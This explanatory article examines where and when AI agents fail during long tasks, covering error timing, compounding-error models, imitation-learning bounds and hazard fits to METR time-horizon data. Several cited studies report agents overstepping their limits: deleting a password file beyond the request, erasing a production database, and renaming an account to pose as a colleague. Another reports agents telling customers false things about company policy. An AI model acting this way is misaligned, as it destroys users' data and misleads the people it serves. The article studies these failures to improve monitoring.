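# Where AI agents fail during long tasks, and why the position of a failure matters

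## Steps, errors and outcomes in an agent's run

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, reading their results and choosing what to do next. Agents now repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and a single attempt at a task can take hundreds of steps. Most evaluations record only whether the attempt succeeded or failed, which leaves out where the trouble began, how it spread and when someone could have noticed it. Researchers have started to recover this information by reading the records of agents' work step by step, looking for harmful actions as well as ordinary mistakes.

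### The parts of a run

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and determines when the attempt ends. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together.

One attempt at a task is a run, and its full ordered record is a trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory of T steps as τ = (s₁, …, s_T). Each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation, which is what the environment returns. In the paper's 2,518 runs, the average length ranged from 10 steps for biological data analysis to 33 for work in a computer terminal, and the longest runs reached 200.

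*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a short coding run that illustrates these parts. The agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. It used GPT-5 with Terminus2, a scaffold that connects a model to a command line. At step 2, the model's thought was that it should find the repository and move into it before building anything. Its action was a command to do that. The command failed, but the terminal printed nothing, so the observation was empty. The agent continued as though the command had worked. At step 6, it ran git commands to set up a branch, again without any output, and in steps 7 to 22 it wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder. At step 23, it ran a git command to stage the pages, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

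The outcome of a run is the state of the environment when the run ends, and the process is everything that happened along the way. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Terminal-Bench, the collection of command-line tasks from which the website run comes, scores only the outcome. Its tests check the final state of the machine and give no credit for intermediate actions. The website run's score is therefore just "failed". An engineer who reads the process can also learn that checking the current folder at step 3 could have exposed the problem before the agent wrote any pages.

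### Four events in a failed run

Up to four different points in a run can count as when it went wrong, and studies that seem to conflict sometimes measure different points.

The first mistake is the earliest step that an annotator labels incorrect. Rahman and colleagues count a step as incorrect if the agent committed to a decision rather than only reading something, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step may offset the error. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so a first mistake is a weak predictor of failure.

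The decisive error is the one that, judged afterwards, determined that the run failed. In the website run it was step 2. If the agent had also mistyped a command at step 1 and corrected it at once, the typing error would have been the first mistake, but step 2 would still have been decisive. Under the counterfactual definition in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a step in a failed run contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that step's action replaced by a correct one, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps carried out correctly. Read literally, this definition could count a harmless early slip as decisive, since a run that continues correctly from that point succeeds anyway. Somebody still has to judge which correction would have made the difference.

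The choice of method can change which step is identified as the error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 coding runs. The agent was only reading at 81% of these steps and editing at 6%, whereas judges' labels fell on edits in 31% of cases. An edit puts a wrong idea into the code, but the agent may have formed that idea several steps earlier, while reading a file. A rule that excludes passive reading, such as the one Rahman and colleagues apply, can easily place the error at a later step of the same run.

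In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace 88 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure, then compared those faults with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked. The two coincided in 40 runs. In 37 others, the traced fault came earlier, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the decisive step.

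Lock-in is the step after which no recovery occurred. Zhao and colleagues place it at step 6 in the website run, when the agent committed to the wrong folder. They call such a run *empirically* unrecoverable because they observed no recovery, which does not prove that recovery was impossible. The website agent could in principle have moved its pages at step 15, but it never did.

The first visible sign of failure is the first step where the record shows that the run has gone wrong, for example through an error message or a failed test. Here it was step 23. A sign can also appear before lock-in, while there is still time to act on it, and in some runs none appears. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use end on a step that looks correct on its own.

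The fix window runs from the decisive error to lock-in, and the observability lag runs from lock-in to the first visible sign. In the website run, the fix window lasted 4 steps and the lag lasted 17, so anyone who waited for an error message would have noticed the problem 17 steps after the window closed. But in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

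### Task errors and safety violations

All four events concern a task that did not get done, but an agent can also fail by violating a safety constraint. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of failure by their consequences. An agent that misses a task requirement leaves an incomplete or incorrect result and can often try again, whereas breaking a safety constraint may do damage that no retry repairs and that good work elsewhere in the run does not offset. Wang and colleagues, for example, class a malformed command from which the agent recovers as a task error, and an unauthorized disclosure of information as a safety failure whatever the final answer.

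Wang and colleagues describe a task partly by a goal condition G and a set 𝒜 of authorized actions. The agent has completed the task if G holds in the final state x_T. It has completed the task in compliance with policy only if, in addition, every action a_t in the run belongs to 𝒜 and the task's other fixed requirements hold throughout. A test of the final state can therefore establish completion but not compliance, which depends on the whole run.

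In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The run still passed the test for task completion, which checked that a temporary file was gone. Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the share of runs in which the agent took an action outside the user's request ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent product and the model. None of the prompts was adversarial. Qu and colleagues also cite a real incident from 2026, in which a coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it.

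Shen and colleagues score completion and safety separately for this reason. A run that finishes the task without crossing a safety boundary is a safe completion, and one that finishes after crossing a boundary is an unsafe completion. They divide unfinished runs the same way. A violation counts even if the agent later repairs the damage, so the agent cannot recover from it as it sometimes can from a first mistake. They also note that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. In that case, one step completes the violation, but no step is wrong by itself.

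The share of reported successes that contain faulty steps depends on what counts as a fault. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models on a customer-service benchmark and classed 27% to 78% of the successes as corrupt, meaning that the agent reached the right end state but broke a procedure. Their criteria include breaking rules, telling a customer something false about company policy, and ignoring a stated preference. A language model did most of the judging. These figures are stronger evidence that pass rates hide faulty procedure than of how often agents do something dangerous.

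### Step number and relative position

Studies report the position of an event in a run either as a step number, counted from the start, or as a relative position, which is the step number divided by the length of the run. Step 10 has a relative position of 0.5 in a run of 20 steps and 0.05 in a run of 200. Zhao and colleagues put the median decisive error at step 7, while Wang and colleagues put the median origin at 0.18 of the run. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long the runs were.

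The same step number can mark different stages of a job when agents work at different paces. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that the scaffold SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as the scaffold OpenHands, so step 15 may be near the end of the job for OpenHands but still early for SWE-agent. Error rates at late steps are also subject to a selection effect. Only long runs reach step 60, and these tend to come from hard tasks, so a high error rate at that step may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the number of steps taken.

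Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) show in *Beyond Resolution Rates* that the choice of comparison can reverse the relationship between run length and failure. For each of 19 coding agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

Relative position corrects for differences in pace but introduces another distortion, because the length of a run depends partly on what went wrong in it. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An error at step 5 has a relative position of 0.25 if the run ends on schedule at step 20, but about 0.06 if the agent flounders until step 80. Relative position also can't be calculated until the run is over, so a monitor watching a live run has to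 rely on the step number.

### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can get the same score even if they fail at different points in a run. In a constructed example, each agent attempts a 20-step task 100 times and commits one unsafe action in 20 of those runs. The early agent always does so in steps 1 to 3, and the late agent always in steps 15 to 20.

| | Early agent | Late agent |
|---|---|---|
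| Steps at which the unsafe action occurs | 1 to 3 | 15 to 20 |
| Relative position | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Unsafe runs over all 20 steps | 20% | 20% |
| Unsafe runs in a test that stops at step 10 | 20% | 0% |

The agents are equally unsafe over full runs, but they need different supervision. Watching only the first three steps will catch every violation by the early agent and none by the late one. The late agent needs either a monitor that is still attentive at step 20 or a check before each risky action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps, with more checks where the stakes are high or the actions are irreversible.

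The position of a failure also determines what a supervisor can still prevent. At step 10, the late agent has done no harm, and stopping it only leaves the task unfinished. The early agent has already acted, and whether the damage can be undone depends on what it did. Partnership on AI lists payments, deleted data and sent messages among the actions that nobody can simply take back. Resetting the agent does not reverse them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have ended the waiting but left the account renamed.

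The last row of the table shows why a short test may not predict a long run. Even a thousand runs of the late agent would show no violations if each were stopped at step 10. Letting the agent finish shorter tasks might reveal the problem, depending on why it acts late. If it does harm while cleaning up at the end of a job, a complete ten-step task will reveal the problem around steps 8 to 10. If the cause is the amount of material accumulated by step 15, the ten-step task will show no violations, and a forty-step task may be worse than the twenty-step one. Shen and colleagues found experimental evidence that accumulated history can matter. They gave GPT-5.5 the same tasks after a short and a long history, with a safety rule stated only at the beginning, and unsafe completions rose from 1.0% to 12.4%.

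Run length can also distort comparisons by making shorter runs look safer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared pairs of coding runs in which one run ended earlier than the other. The number of runs with an unsafe request fell from 167 to 30 out of 8,868. Part of that drop may have occurred only because shorter runs offer fewer chances to make such a request, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from a real change in behaviour.

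One remedy is to record the number of steps until the first violation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends this measure for distinguishing agents that fail immediately from agents that drift into unsafe behaviour. In runs with a violation, the number would be between 1 and 3 for the early agent and between 15 and 20 for the late agent. The other 80 runs of each agent have no such number because they completed 20 steps without a violation. Statisticians call such runs censored, and they don't prove that step 21 would have been safe.

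## What the mathematics of compounding errors predicts

In the simplest model of a long run, every step has the same probability p of being correct, the steps are independent, and any error makes the run fail. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps.

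Solving for n shows that the success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When s = 0.5, it is a half-life, which researchers have also fitted to the success rates of real agents. The table gives the horizon length to the nearest step for three levels of success.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
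|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging because progress can appear to level off on single-step tests while the length of task that an agent can finish keeps doubling. To go from 64 to 128 steps at 50% success, for example, an agent's accuracy per step has to rise only from 98.9% to 99.5%. The last column is less encouraging, since an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step can manage only ten steps when a job needs 99% reliability.

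### LeCun's argument

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, presented the same formula on a slide that called autoregressive language models "doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time and builds on what it has already written. In the version in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun wrote on the slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The trade publication PPC Land reported that he repeated the verdict at a seminar in September 2025.

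Sinha and colleagues say the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, with each error independent of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. LeCun conceded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence is "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether an answer that goes wrong might be drawn back toward the truth, since training data presumably contain a lot of truth. LeCun replied that training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts, and that nothing brings a model back when it is outside that part.

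Long runs fail more often than the formula predicts if the error rate rises during a run, and less often if agents repair their errors. Self-conditioning, where earlier errors make new ones more likely, matters only if a run can still succeed after some errors. It can't change the outcome in LeCun's model, because the first error already ruins the answer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses the formula to calculate that the chance of a fully correct text drops to half after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%. Agents write far more than that. A run of 30 steps with 300 tokens each contains 9,000 tokens, and e would have to be below 0.008% for half of such runs to succeed. Some models do have error rates about that low on simple work. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers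 in one turn and reached the correct total at least 80% of the time. By the formula, that is about one error per 10,000 additions, unless the model corrected some of its own errors along the way.

Results like this don't contradict the algebra, but they make it hard to believe in a substantial rate of errors that no model can repair. Miranda proposes to settle the question by plotting success against length for systems that can check their own output, and seeing whether a formula that includes recovery fits the curve better than (1 − e)ⁿ. Agents are well placed to recover because the environment returns a result after every action, and some of those results are error messages.

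### Why an early mistake can cost more than a late one

The formula pⁿ measures only the chance that a run succeeds, so it treats a fatal error at step 2 the same as one at step 90. An older result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, also accounts for how much of the run is lost. If a program learns to drive in a racing game this way, the recordings show only the positions that a good driver gets into. One wrong turn takes the program to a part of the track that the recordings never show, where it is likely to go wrong again.

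*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a learner imitates an expert, the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has H steps, the learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε at any one step, and each step off the expert's path adds at most one point of loss. The learner's expected loss compared with the expert is then at most min(H, εH²), up to a constant factor.

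*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since the learner must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong. If it also gets every later step wrong, it loses H − t + 1 steps in total. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over all t gives the expected loss. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make the first error, and the other from the number of steps left to lose once it happens. The loss is capped at H because the task has only H steps.

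For example, suppose an agent loses one point at its first error and at every step after it. In a 100-step task, it loses 100 points if the first error is at step 1 and 10 if it is at step 91. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the expected loss is 4.9 points. In a 200-step task it is 18.8, nearly four times as much for twice the length. If the agent recovered immediately after each mistake, the expected losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

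This applies to an agent when losses build up step by step, such as wasted computing time, work that someone has to redo, or damage that continues until somebody notices. It does not apply to pass-or-fail scoring, because an early error and a late error both fail the whole task.

### When the quadratic cost can be avoided

Recovery can reduce the growth in extra cost from H² to H, where H is the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is at most uεH. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to H. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task,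 u is about as large as H, and the bound grows with H² again.

This guarantee requires a low error rate in the situations the learner gets into, including the bad ones. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. Sinha and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can serve a similar purpose in language models, because a model that trains on its own output can learn to correct its mistakes.

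Asking the expert does not always prevent quadratic growth, however. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved that if the learner does not know how the environment responds to its actions, its worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square of H under any algorithm, even one that can question the expert while acting. In a situation it has never seen, such a learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that a learner that does know where actions lead can plan its way back to familiar situations. Its loss grows with H to the power 1.5, which is the best possible rate in general.

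These worst cases allow the right behaviour to be unrelated from one step to the next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that use the same policy at every step, as a language model does with its weights. The learners are trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises them for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With a fixed number of full-length demonstrations and an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only in proportion to H when every step carries a reward. When the total reward has a fixed limit, as in a pass-or-fail task, the guarantee does not get worse with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert. Text generation gave a similar but less clear-cut result.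 If the expert varies its actions in the same situation, the shortfall can again grow with the square of H.

How fast errors grow also depends on the kind of action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force a robot's motor applies. This can happen when the learned policy is smooth and simple, even if disturbances to the system die out by themselves. Errors grow at most polynomially when actions are discrete choices, such as tokens, so the exponential result applies more to robotics than to agents that type commands.

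None of these theorems gives a failure rate for a particular language-model agent. They show that how much harm errors do depends on whether recovery is possible and whether the agent has learned to recover, as well as on the number of steps.

### A model with recovery

Miranda's alternative to LeCun's formula has two states, on track and off track, and a run that goes off track has some chance of returning. Adding a third state that a run can never leave makes the model more useful for agents. The run is then always clean (on track), contaminated (off track) or failed. At each step, a clean run has probability q of a mistake that contaminates it. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good (lock-in) with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

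Let f be the probability that a contamination ends in failure and not in recovery. At the next step the run fails with probability b, or it stays contaminated with probability 1 − b − r and faces the same odds again. So

f = b + (1 − b − r)f, which gives f = b/(b + r).

If b is 0.1 and r is 0.3, a quarter of contaminations end in failure and the rest in recovery. These proportions do not depend on the entry rate q, so how often an agent errs does not determine how likely it is to recover from an error.

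When contaminations are rare and short, runs fail at a rate of roughly q × b/(b + r) per step. With q at 1%, that rate is 0.25%, and half the runs fail within about 285 steps, compared with 69 if every mistake were fatal. Halving the rate of mistakes would halve the failure rate. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.6 would cut it almost as much, to 0.14%.

If b is above zero, recovery slows the exponential decline but doesn't stop it, so a long enough run will almost certainly fail. If b is zero, the model reduces to Miranda's two states, and the share of runs on track settles at r/(q + r), or 97% with these numbers. LeCun's conclusion about very long outputs therefore depends on whether some errors are irreversible. The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied often recovered from errors, so r is clearly above zero for them.

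Some safety violations count even if the agent later repairs the damage, so there is no recovery rate to include when predicting them. The independent-step formula therefore fits these violations better than ordinary mistakes, provided the risk per step is constant. At a risk of 0.1% per step, about 10% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one violation.

The ratio b/(b + r) also assumes that the run continues until the contamination is resolved, but real runs can end before then. Suppose the final test counts an unrepaired mistake as a failure. With the same values of b and r, a mistake with many steps left leads to failure 25% of the time, a mistake with two steps left does so 52% of the time, and a mistake on the last step always does. In a pass-or-fail task with recovery, a late mistake can therefore be more likely to cause failure than an early one, the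 reverse of Ross and Bagnell's result. The rates may also change during a run, for example if an error becomes harder to undo once the agent has built other work on it.

### Where first errors fall when every step is equally risky

Annotators of failed runs often find that errors begin early. This is evidence of especially difficult opening steps only if the errors come earlier than they would if all steps were equally risky.

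The hazard at a step is the chance that an error happens there, provided that none has happened before. If it has the same value h at every step, the first error falls on step t with probability h(1 − h)^(t−1), the same expression as in the imitation-learning argument. It gets smaller as t grows because fewer and fewer runs reach step t without an error. Among runs of n steps that contain an error, the share whose first error falls within the first k steps is

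(1 − (1 − h)^k) / (1 − (1 − h)^n).

In 100-step runs with a hazard of 1% per step, 63.4% of runs contain an error and 22.2% have their first error in the first 25 steps, so 35% of first errors fall in the first quarter of the run. With a hazard of 5%, 99.4% of runs contain an error and 72.3% have their first error in the first 25 steps, which raises the first quarter's share to 73%.

| Constant hazard per step | Steps 1–25 | Steps 26–50 | Steps 51–75 | Steps 76–100 | Median first error |
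|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | step 49 |
| 1% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 16% | step 38 |
| 5% | 73% | 20% | 6% | 2% | step 14 |

Within each row, every step is equally hard. An agent that errs often will have its first errors clustered near the start whatever the task, so early first errors do not show that early steps are harder. If first errors were spread evenly, the risk at each step would be rising, because fewer runs would still be error-free. For example, if 63.4% of 100-step runs contained an error and the first errors were spread evenly, the chance of a first error among runs still error-free would rise from 0.6% at the first step to 1.7% at the last.

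The longer kind of run that Wang and colleagues sampled had a median length of 33 steps. In a run of that length, a constant hazard of about 11% per step would put the median first error at 0.18 of the run, which matches their median origin. At that hazard, 98% of such runs would contain an error. Their data cannot test this prediction because they annotated only failed runs. The estimated hazard at step t is the number of runs whose first error occurs at that step, divided by the number that reached it without an error, including those that went on to succeed.

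When tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard measured across a collection of runs can fall even if it stays constant within each run. Suppose half the runs have a constant hazard of 1% and the other half 5%. At step 1 the average is 3%. By step 50 most of the harder runs have already had their first error, so the remaining error-free runs are mainly easy ones and the measured hazard is 1.5%. To find out whether the early steps are really harder, researchers have to compare steps within tasks of similar difficulty.

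## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about risk within a task

Annotating runs step by step is slow, so evaluators have far more data on whether agents complete tasks than on where they go wrong. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and several researchers have tried to infer from the shape of that decline how the hazard changes during a task. They first inferred that it is constant and later that it falls as the task goes on, but the same success rates are also compatible with a hazard that rises.

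### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length, or human time, is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the agent six independent runs at each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success is

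S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The curve also doesn't follow any task from beginning to end. Each task has only one length, so the success rate at four hours comes from a different set of tasks than the rate at one hour.

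Time horizons grew so fast in 2026 that METR's tasks became too easy to measure them well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By March, the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking that number literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

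The human times are also rough for the longest tasks. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

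### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed an explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the independent-step formula with minutes in place of steps, so success falls exponentially with task length and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so if Ord is right, it should succeed on about half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

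The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

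Ord's suggested explanation is that long tasks contain many subtasks, an agent must succeed at all of them, and agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than they would have under a constant hazard. They succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would have reduced their success rate to 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the gap because it halves the rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

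### Hamilton's Weibull fit and Ord's revision

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change over time. The curve is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where the scale s sets how long tasks can get before success drops and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard falls if k is below 1, as it does for a product whose defects mostly show up in the first days of use, and rises if k is above 1, as it does with ageing.

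Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task would be 40% of the hazard one hour in. The table shows what different values of k imply for performers with the same 50% horizon.

| Shape k | Success at a tenth of the horizon | At the horizon | At 4 times the horizon | At 10 times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
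| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (many AI agents) | 84% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

A low k is therefore good for very long tasks and bad for very short ones.

These results led Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord was convinced by the finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. As models improved, their hazard fell by a similar factor at every point in a task, while k changed little.

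The two-parameter curves differ most at high success rates. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible on prior grounds, and concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR (2026) explains that its curve can't fit high and low success rates separately because it has only two parameters, so an agent that improves on tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

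The conclusion that the risk of failure falls during a task treats success on tasks of different lengths as though it were survival to different points in the same task. If the risk really did fall, a supervisor could watch the start of a run closely and relax later.

### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's success curves cannot support the claim that hazards decline. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard inferred from these curves fall, just as it can with the measured hazard of first errors. Zhao's paper is separate from the study of coding runs by Zhao, Li and colleagues.

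Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones.

| Human time of the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk per half hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95.8% | 50.0% | 72.9% | 27% |
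| 1 hour | 91.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 84.1% | 6.3% | 45.2% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 4% |

The risk of failure in each half hour stays at 4% on an easy task and 50% on a hard one. An analyst who sees only the averages would conclude that the risk falls from 27% to 4%. The average falls because hard tasks account for a third of the successes at 30 minutes but almost none by four hours. A Weibull curve drawn through the averages at those two times would have a shape parameter of 0.57, close to the 0.6 that convinced Ord.

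Demographers and statisticians have known about this effect for decades, and Ord had already acknowledged in a footnote to a 2025 essay that it could be present in METR's data. Zhao showed that some mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve as any log-logistic with β of 1 or less, or any Weibull with a shape of 1 or less. A hazard that rises within each task can also produce these curves. For a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, Zhao constructed three populations of tasks, one in which the hazard falls within each task, one in which it stays constant and one in which it rises. All three gave the same success rate at every length.

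If every task has a Weibull hazard of the same shape and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, the fitted shape is therefore only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. With an estimate of 0.6, the true k could be 0.6, 1 or 2. In one of Zhao's simulations, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard (k = 1). More data of the same kind would make the fitted curve more precise but would not determine the true k.

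METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for agents and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. If success rates on tasks of different lengths were treated as survival data, agents would seem to almost stop failing between minutes 2 and 30 of a task. The flat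 range more likely reflects which tasks happen to take people 2 minutes and which take 30.

The comparison between humans and AI agents has the same problem. The human curve combines different people as well as different tasks, and variation in either would lower the fitted shape. A shape of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that a person's risk of failure falls faster during a task than an agent's does.

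### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on each task helps show how much the tasks differ in difficulty for it. If every one-hour task in the example had the average 58.4% chance of success, two runs would both succeed 34.0% of the time. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, both runs would succeed 58.4% of the time. In the example, both runs succeed 45.2% of the time, which is the average of 91.7% squared and 25% squared.

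That figure is also the success rate for a single run on a two-hour task, because under a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. This holds for easy and hard tasks separately, so it also holds for their average. If the hazard rose during each task, risk would build up faster with length, and a single task with the same success rate as two one-hour runs would be shorter than two hours. If the hazard fell, that task would be longer than two hours.

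Zhao turned this into a way to estimate the Weibull shape parameter, k. If the hazard is Weibull, two runs of a task of length t are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a task of length 2^(1/k) × t is to succeed. The multiplier is 2 when k is 1, about 1.4 when k is 2 and about 3.2 when k is 0.6. An analyst can find the multiplier from measured success rates and solve for k.

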